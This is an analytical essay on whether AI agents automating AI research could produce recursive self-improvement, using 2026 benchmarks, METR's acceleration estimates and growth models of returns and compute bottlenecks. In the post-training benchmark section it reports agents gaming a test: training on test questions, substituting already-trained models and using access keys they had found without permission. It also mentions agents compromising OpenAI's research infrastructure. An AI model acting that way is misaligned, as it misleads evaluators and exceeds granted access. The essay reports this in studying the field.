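In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude-based agents ran a whole research project, proposing and designing all the experiments themselves. They worked on the weak-to-strong problem that Burns and colleagues had studied at OpenAI, and the score was again the share of the gap recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in roughly a week. The agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, recovered 97 percent.

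The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. Two people working normal hours for a week would spend about 80 hours, so the agents used about ten times as many. That matters less than it would for people, because $22.50 an hour is cheap for research.

A more serious limitation is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents had a single score to optimize. Some of the agents' methods may have suited the experimental set-up better than the general problem.

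### Training recipes

*Post-training* is the work of turning a base model into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do it alone. Each agent received a small base model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one GPU. It had to find its own data and write its own training code.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored a weighted average of 23.2 percent across four base models and seven benchmarks. The developers' own post-trained versions of those models scored 51.1 percent.

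| Benchmark | Base model | Base model shown examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Trained by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Writing Python functions | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
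| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |

The result is less impressive beside the third column, where putting a few worked examples in the prompt, with no training, raised the base models' weighted average from 7.5 to 18.1 percent. On every benchmark except function calling, the models Opus 4.6 trained scored about the same as the prompted base models or worse. Much of the training probably taught the models to answer in the right format.

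Agents can do well when they have a narrow, clearly scored goal, such as function calling. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 percent on a function-calling benchmark, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version. The agent had to improve only that score, while Google had to make its model good at many things.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading models that someone else had already post-trained, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Rank and colleagues used a language model to check for contaminated data or a substituted model, and they gave any run it flagged the base model's score.

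These scores are from March 2026, and agents had been improving quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored only 9.9 percent. *TrainExplorer* (2026) tests newer agents on the benchmark, including ones that run on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that have raised scores by giving agents a more structured workflow, with separate steps for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo itself generates post-training tasks that developers can use to train a model. Training on these tasks is closer to a recursive gain than improving the harness, because it is meant to make the model itself better at training models.

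#### Changing how a model learns

An agent can do well on PostTrainBench by finding good data. Chi and colleagues designed AI4AI-Bench to test whether agents can improve the training algorithm, because every later training run can reuse such an improvement. They used ten research projects, each with a different kind of algorithm. An agent had four hours on one GPU to rewrite the code, with a quick test to guide it. The researchers then ran the rewritten code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result with a test the agent could not run. They ran and scored the original code in the same way.

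A score of 0.1 means that the new code did as well as the original. Above that,

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (share of the remaining distance to a perfect result).

In one task, the agent must remove parameters from a language model while keeping its predictions good. Cutting the model's perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2 lowers the logarithm of perplexity by 30 percent and earns a score of 0.37.

Across 290 attempts by six systems, the average score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best with 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.191. In 124 attempts the new code did worse than the original. A company would discard those versions, so it would lose computing time but no progress.

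Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 altered only things like settings and time budgets. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example its objective or its data, and scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the first group. When the agents reasoned for longer, they attempted such changes in 64 percent of submissions instead of 8 percent. Longer reasoning may also improve how well an agent carries out these changes, so a weak agent wouldn't necessarily do better by attempting them.

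The scale is also severe, because a perfect score on the perplexity task would require predicting every word of ordinary text with certainty, which no algorithm can do. Chi and colleagues did not test people, so a score of 0.250 could be better or worse than a good researcher would manage in four hours. The benchmark results do establish that agents can improve published training algorithms in a fair comparison, but not reliably.

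### Choosing what to try

Anthropic tested the research judgement of Claude models on 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It gave each model the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which also had access to how the session ended, compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better in 64 percent of cases, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025.

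Anthropic selected moments when the human choice was poor, so the 64 percent figure doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If both rates held everywhere, researchers would have to choose poorly at least 68 percent of the time for Claude to win more than half of all comparisons. It would be more realistic to have the model suggest alternatives and let the researcher decide, provided the researcher can tell which suggestions are better.

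OpenAI's September report found that very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. By November there were signs of change. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff credited people with a sample of the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's Codex agent had helped generate key insights for pretraining that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff still criticised the agents' research judgement, though one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

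Anthropic has also estimated the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, that share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic weighted tasks by how long they would take a person, and relied partly on Claude's own ratings.

### How much faster models improve

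OpenAI's November report includes an index, OpenAI ECI, that comes closer than these measures to showing directly whether better models arrive sooner. ECI stands for Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. If a company's models start gaining points faster, its progress on those benchmarks has sped up.

But such an index measures the models, not who improved them, and it would also rise faster if the company bought more chips or hired more people. It leaves out abilities that benchmarks miss, which may include research judgement. Whether progress is "twice as fast" also depends on the index's scale, as with Chalmers's measures of intelligence.

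METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to separate the causes at Anthropic. Over 11 weeks, its researchers examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The Rundown AI gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the historical rate of improvement on clearly defined tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

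*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

Taken at face value, these figures imply that Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and that AI sped up progress by a further factor of about 1.6. This fits the company's own assessment in August, reported by Benzinga (2026), that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company had also become less confident of this, because its models were reaching the maximum scores on the tests it relied on. In a separate *Review of the "Risks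 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This assumes that the acceleration continues. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it within a year, but a single comparison of two periods cannot show whether the rate will keep rising.

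Whether computation counts as work also matters. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth over $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at list prices. Emberson found the same trend in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Computation may be replacing human work, as Sunehag described, without reducing the total amount of work. The acceleration is therefore good evidence that a company and its models together improve faster than before, but weaker evidence that each model produces the next improvement with less work.

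### What people still do

People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. In July 2026, after agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while staff strengthened the safeguards.

People also step in during the work. In the six months before the September report, agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. At Anthropic, Claude has diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

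As of early December 2026, no company has announced a leading model that AI built without people. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. By March 2028, it hopes to have an automated AI researcher, which would still work under human supervision.

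## Whether improvement gets harder faster than systems get better

In the standard economic model of research, growth can become explosive even as ideas get harder to find, depending on a number called *r*. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress keeps speeding up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Published figures for AI imply values both above and below 1.

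### The growth equation

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that when *A* doubles, developers need half as much compute to train a model of a given ability. Let *R* be research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* = *c* *R*^*λ* *A*^(−*β*),

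where *c* is a constant.

- *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If *λ* is 0.6, twice the effort makes *A* grow about 1.5 times as fast.
- *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5 and effort stays the same, doubling *A* cuts its growth rate by 29 percent.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the compute needed to run a model falls as fast as the compute needed to train it, doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Effort then rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). This rate increases with *A* only if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1.

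The table compares two cases, both with *λ* = 0.6.

| | *β* = 0.5 | *β* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Extra effort needed to keep growth steady after *A* doubles | 78% | 138% |
| Extra effort that the doubling supplies | 100% | 100% |
| Change in growth rate with each doubling | +7% | −10% |
| Time for ten doublings if the first takes 6 months | 45 months | 100 months |

In the first case, the doublings come so quickly that *A* would become infinite after about seven and a half years. The model must therefore stop being accurate before then. In the second case, *A* never stops growing, but each doubling takes 11 percent longer than the last.

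Because the number of chips is fixed, the time a doubling takes is proportional to the chip-hours it uses. In this model, an *r* above 1 therefore means that each system doubles its own efficiency with less computation than its predecessor needed, which is a recursive gain. An *r* above 1 is also a rough, measurable counterpart to Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

### Estimating *r* from past growth

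While people do the research, *r* can be estimated from historical trends. If *A* grows at a steady rate, the extra effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, which happens when

*r* = growth rate of *A* / growth rate of *R*.

So *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. As Sunehag recounts, they found in 2020 that research effort had risen while research productivity had fallen across a range of industries, products and firms. This is good evidence that *β* is above zero, but neither it nor the history Thorstad relies on shows that *r* is below 1.

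Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated both growth rates for AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One study they used found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Another found that the cost of running a model of a given ability had halved about every 3.6 months, partly because hardware got cheaper and profit margins shrank. They settled on a doubling time of 6 months for software efficiency. They compared this with growth in the number of researchers and concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts *r* above 1.

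That conclusion is sensitive to both growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and report that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year. Counting only staff as research effort gives the following values of *r*.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | *r* if staff doubles each year | *r* if staff triples each year |
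|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining, an earlier estimate) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 4-fold (Eth and Davidson) | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Most of these values are above 1, but the rows measure different things. The tenfold estimate, for example, includes post-training, where some of the progress comes from buying better data. If much of the apparent software progress comes from better data, a company with AI researchers but no new data would progress more slowly than the table suggests.

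There are also fewer independent studies than publications. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) acknowledges that its analysis and Eth and Davidson's both rely heavily on estimates from one 2024 study. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a study by Ege Erdil and colleagues, which it calls the most detailed on returns to software research, and concludes that returns may be high enough for growth to accelerate but that the evidence is not conclusive.

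Individual systems give more direct evidence of diminishing returns. AlphaZero's networks needed ten times as much compute for each additional 500 Elo points in Hex, and AIDE² made most of its gains in the first half of its run. But neither result can be converted into a value of *r*, because Elo points and benchmark scores do not measure efficiency.

Even a value of *r* above 1 would not show how far the acceleration could go. Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60 percent that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten. These estimates are judgements informed by a model, so they are subject to the model's uncertainty about *r*.

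### Experiments need chips

The calculation so far counts only thinking as research effort. But AI researchers also have to test their ideas, which requires chips, and better software does not supply more chips. A company with a thousand times as many AI researchers and no more chips might have a thousand times as many ideas to test on the same machines.

How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If *σ* is 2 and researchers' wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will use about 2 percent more compute per researcher. If *σ* is 0.5, it will use only about 0.5 percent more, because its researchers cannot do much with extra compute.

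The next table shows how research effort changes when research labour grows and compute stays fixed. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

| *σ* | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case implies for growth. If *σ* is above 1, *r* must still exceed 1. If *σ* is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed 1, so with a weight of one-third, *r* would have to be above 3. If *σ* is below 1, more AI researchers eventually add almost nothing, and growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

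The middle case can reverse Eth and Davidson's conclusion. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used figures from AI companies that imply yearly growth of about 3-fold in software efficiency, 3.7-fold in research compute and 2.3-fold in labour. If labour is the only input, *r* is about 1.3. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, total input grew faster than labour, so *r* falls to just under 1. Automation multiplies only labour, which has the remaining third of the weight, so the effective return is about 0.3.

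#### One dataset and two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. If companies buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the two inputs are good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58, which is high enough for an explosion if *r* is above 1.

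In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced a company's total compute with the number of experiments it could run on models nearly as large as the best current ones. Researchers may need to test ideas at that size, and the best models keep growing. The estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

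The two versions give different results because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If the price of a calculation halves but the largest models need four times as many calculations, an experiment at that scale costs twice as much. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that compute can replace labour if compute is priced by the calculation, but that labour cannot replace compute if it is priced by the large experiment.

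The data cannot show which unit is right. Whitfill and Wu had the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, when it was reportedly 1 to 3, and they applied it to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. It also means that prices can explain only differences in headcount once the second version controls for training compute, so a small estimate is not surprising. A later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts OpenAI's experiments at 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs at 10 percent, a ratio of 9 to 1. Both results could be undermined if the ratio changed over time, though not if it is only wrong by a constant factor.

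There seems to be no better estimate yet. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed only Whitfill and Wu's study and called its findings inconclusive. Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argues that inputs elsewhere in the economy often complement each other, which is a reason to expect a low *σ* here too. But a low *σ* would limit how much compute can help a fixed staff. If *σ* is 0.5 and the inputs have equal weights, unlimited compute would at most double research effort. That is hard to reconcile with how much companies spend on compute, unless experiments have to grow with the models.

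#### Whether experiments get cheaper

The disagreement is about how large a useful experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. That helps if researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed ability, but not if they have to experiment on models close to the current best, because better algorithms improve the best model as much as the test model.

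Hans Gundlach and colleagues found some support for the objection. Pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, so part of the progress appears only when developers also use more compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which better algorithms help until *A* matches the amount of training compute and then do nothing until developers add more. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest another explanation. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips, and with a fixed supply they might have looked for different ones.

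*σ* may also change as research changes. Whitfill notes that if *σ* starts above 1 and later falls below 1, an explosion could begin and then fizzle out.

### Feedback through chips and money

All of this assumes a fixed stock of chips, but AI can also help design chips and earn the money to buy them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model several fields of research that make one another more productive, in an economy where higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

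In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the condition, the strengths of the loops must add up to more than 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.8 would fall short by itself but would be enough with another 0.3 from economic feedback. Acceleration is therefore still possible if *r* is below 1, but it would depend on chips and investment, which respond more slowly than software.

In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to recent AI trends, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks do not change this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. But full automation of software research is an assumption of the simulation, so the result is not evidence of when, or whether, AI will achieve it.

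Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds of 50 percent that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65 percent for the chip technology loop and 80 percent for the chip production loop.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the software loop is already strong enough, while people still do much of the research. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and take *r* to be about 1, because software efficiency, research staff and chips have each roughly tripled every year. With *r* at 1, the loop is strong enough only if a 1 percent rise in *A* adds at least 1 percent to research effort. They estimate that a 1 percent rise in *A* raises the index by 0.065 points, so each point on the index must add about 15 percent to research effort.

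Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI did not speed up Anthropic's engineers at that time and makes them four times as productive now, each point raised their productivity by about 9 percent. Under those assumptions, the loop would have about 60 percent of the strength it needs.

That is probably too high as an average. The fourfold figure comes from the engineers' own estimates and covers only labour, not all research effort. If labour has a weight of one-third, each point added only about 3 percent to research effort. But the gain per point may have risen recently. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, each of the last 4 added 19 percent to productivity, or about 6 percent to research effort with the same weight. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not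 yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

### Work per improvement and the pace of progress

Anthropic's recent acceleration is weak evidence that each improvement takes less work, because computation may be replacing human work. Sunehag relates both kinds of work to the time an improvement takes. If a project can do *θ*ₕ hours of human work and *θ*ₘ hours of machine work per day, an improvement that needs *h* hours of one and *m* of the other takes at least

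max(*h*/*θ*ₕ, *m*/*θ*ₘ)

days. It takes exactly that long if the two kinds of work can fully overlap.

A hypothetical company can do 100 hours of human work and 5,000 hours of machine work a day, and it makes three improvements of the same size.

| Improvement | Human hours | Machine hours | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Second | 400 | 40,000 | 8 |
| Third | 160 | 160,000 | 32 |

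The second improvement takes four times as much computation as the first but arrives sooner, because people were the bottleneck. By the third, machines are the bottleneck, and the project slows down sharply. If the company quadruples its machines first, the third improvement also takes 8 days. Someone who tracked only how long each improvement took would then see steady progress and miss the growing amount of computation required.

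The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the computation needed for each improvement doubled every year, a company whose chips grew at that rate could make 65 percent more improvements each year than the year before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so OpenAI may well be using more machine work for each improvement.

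Companies also benefit from work done elsewhere. Developers and coding agents made 7.38 billion commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub in September 2026, over five times as many as a year earlier, and companies train new models on some of that code. Leaving this work out of the accounts makes each of a company's improvements seem to take less effort than it does.

The growth equation gives the same result. If *r* is 0.8 and software efficiency triples every year, growth speeds up whenever research effort grows more than about 3.9-fold a year. A company can achieve that for a while by buying chips and hiring people, so the recent acceleration is compatible with an *r* above or below 1.

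### Measurements that would settle the sign

AI companies already have much of the missing data. To calculate *r*, researchers need to know the training compute of models released since 2024 and how much each company spends on staff, experiments and running models for research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the last of these. Researchers also need prices, because a company that spends twice as much on chips that cost half as much gets four times the computing power.

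Historical growth rates will become less useful as AI takes over research, because the formula for *r* assumes steady growth. Researchers will then need experiments. To measure *σ*, a company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, using AI agents as the labour to save money. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, *σ* is low.

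A company could also measure how much each new model adds to research by randomly assigning teams either the old model or the new one and giving every team the same compute. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a model one index point better would have to raise a team's total research output by 15 percent.

The most direct test of the sign of the effect would hold hardware fixed. Each new model would get the same chips and the same human help, and would have to halve the compute needed to train a test model to a set score, starting from the best method its predecessor had found. With the two values of *r* in the first table, the chip-hours needed to achieve each halving would fall by 7 percent or rise by 11 percent from one halving to the next. Noise could easily hide either change, but after five such steps the chip-hours would have fallen by 29 percent or risen by 68 percent.

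Researchers should run the test with both small and large models. If each halving became easier for small models but harder for large ones, the likely reason would be a shortage of compute for experiments, which more AI researchers would not fix.
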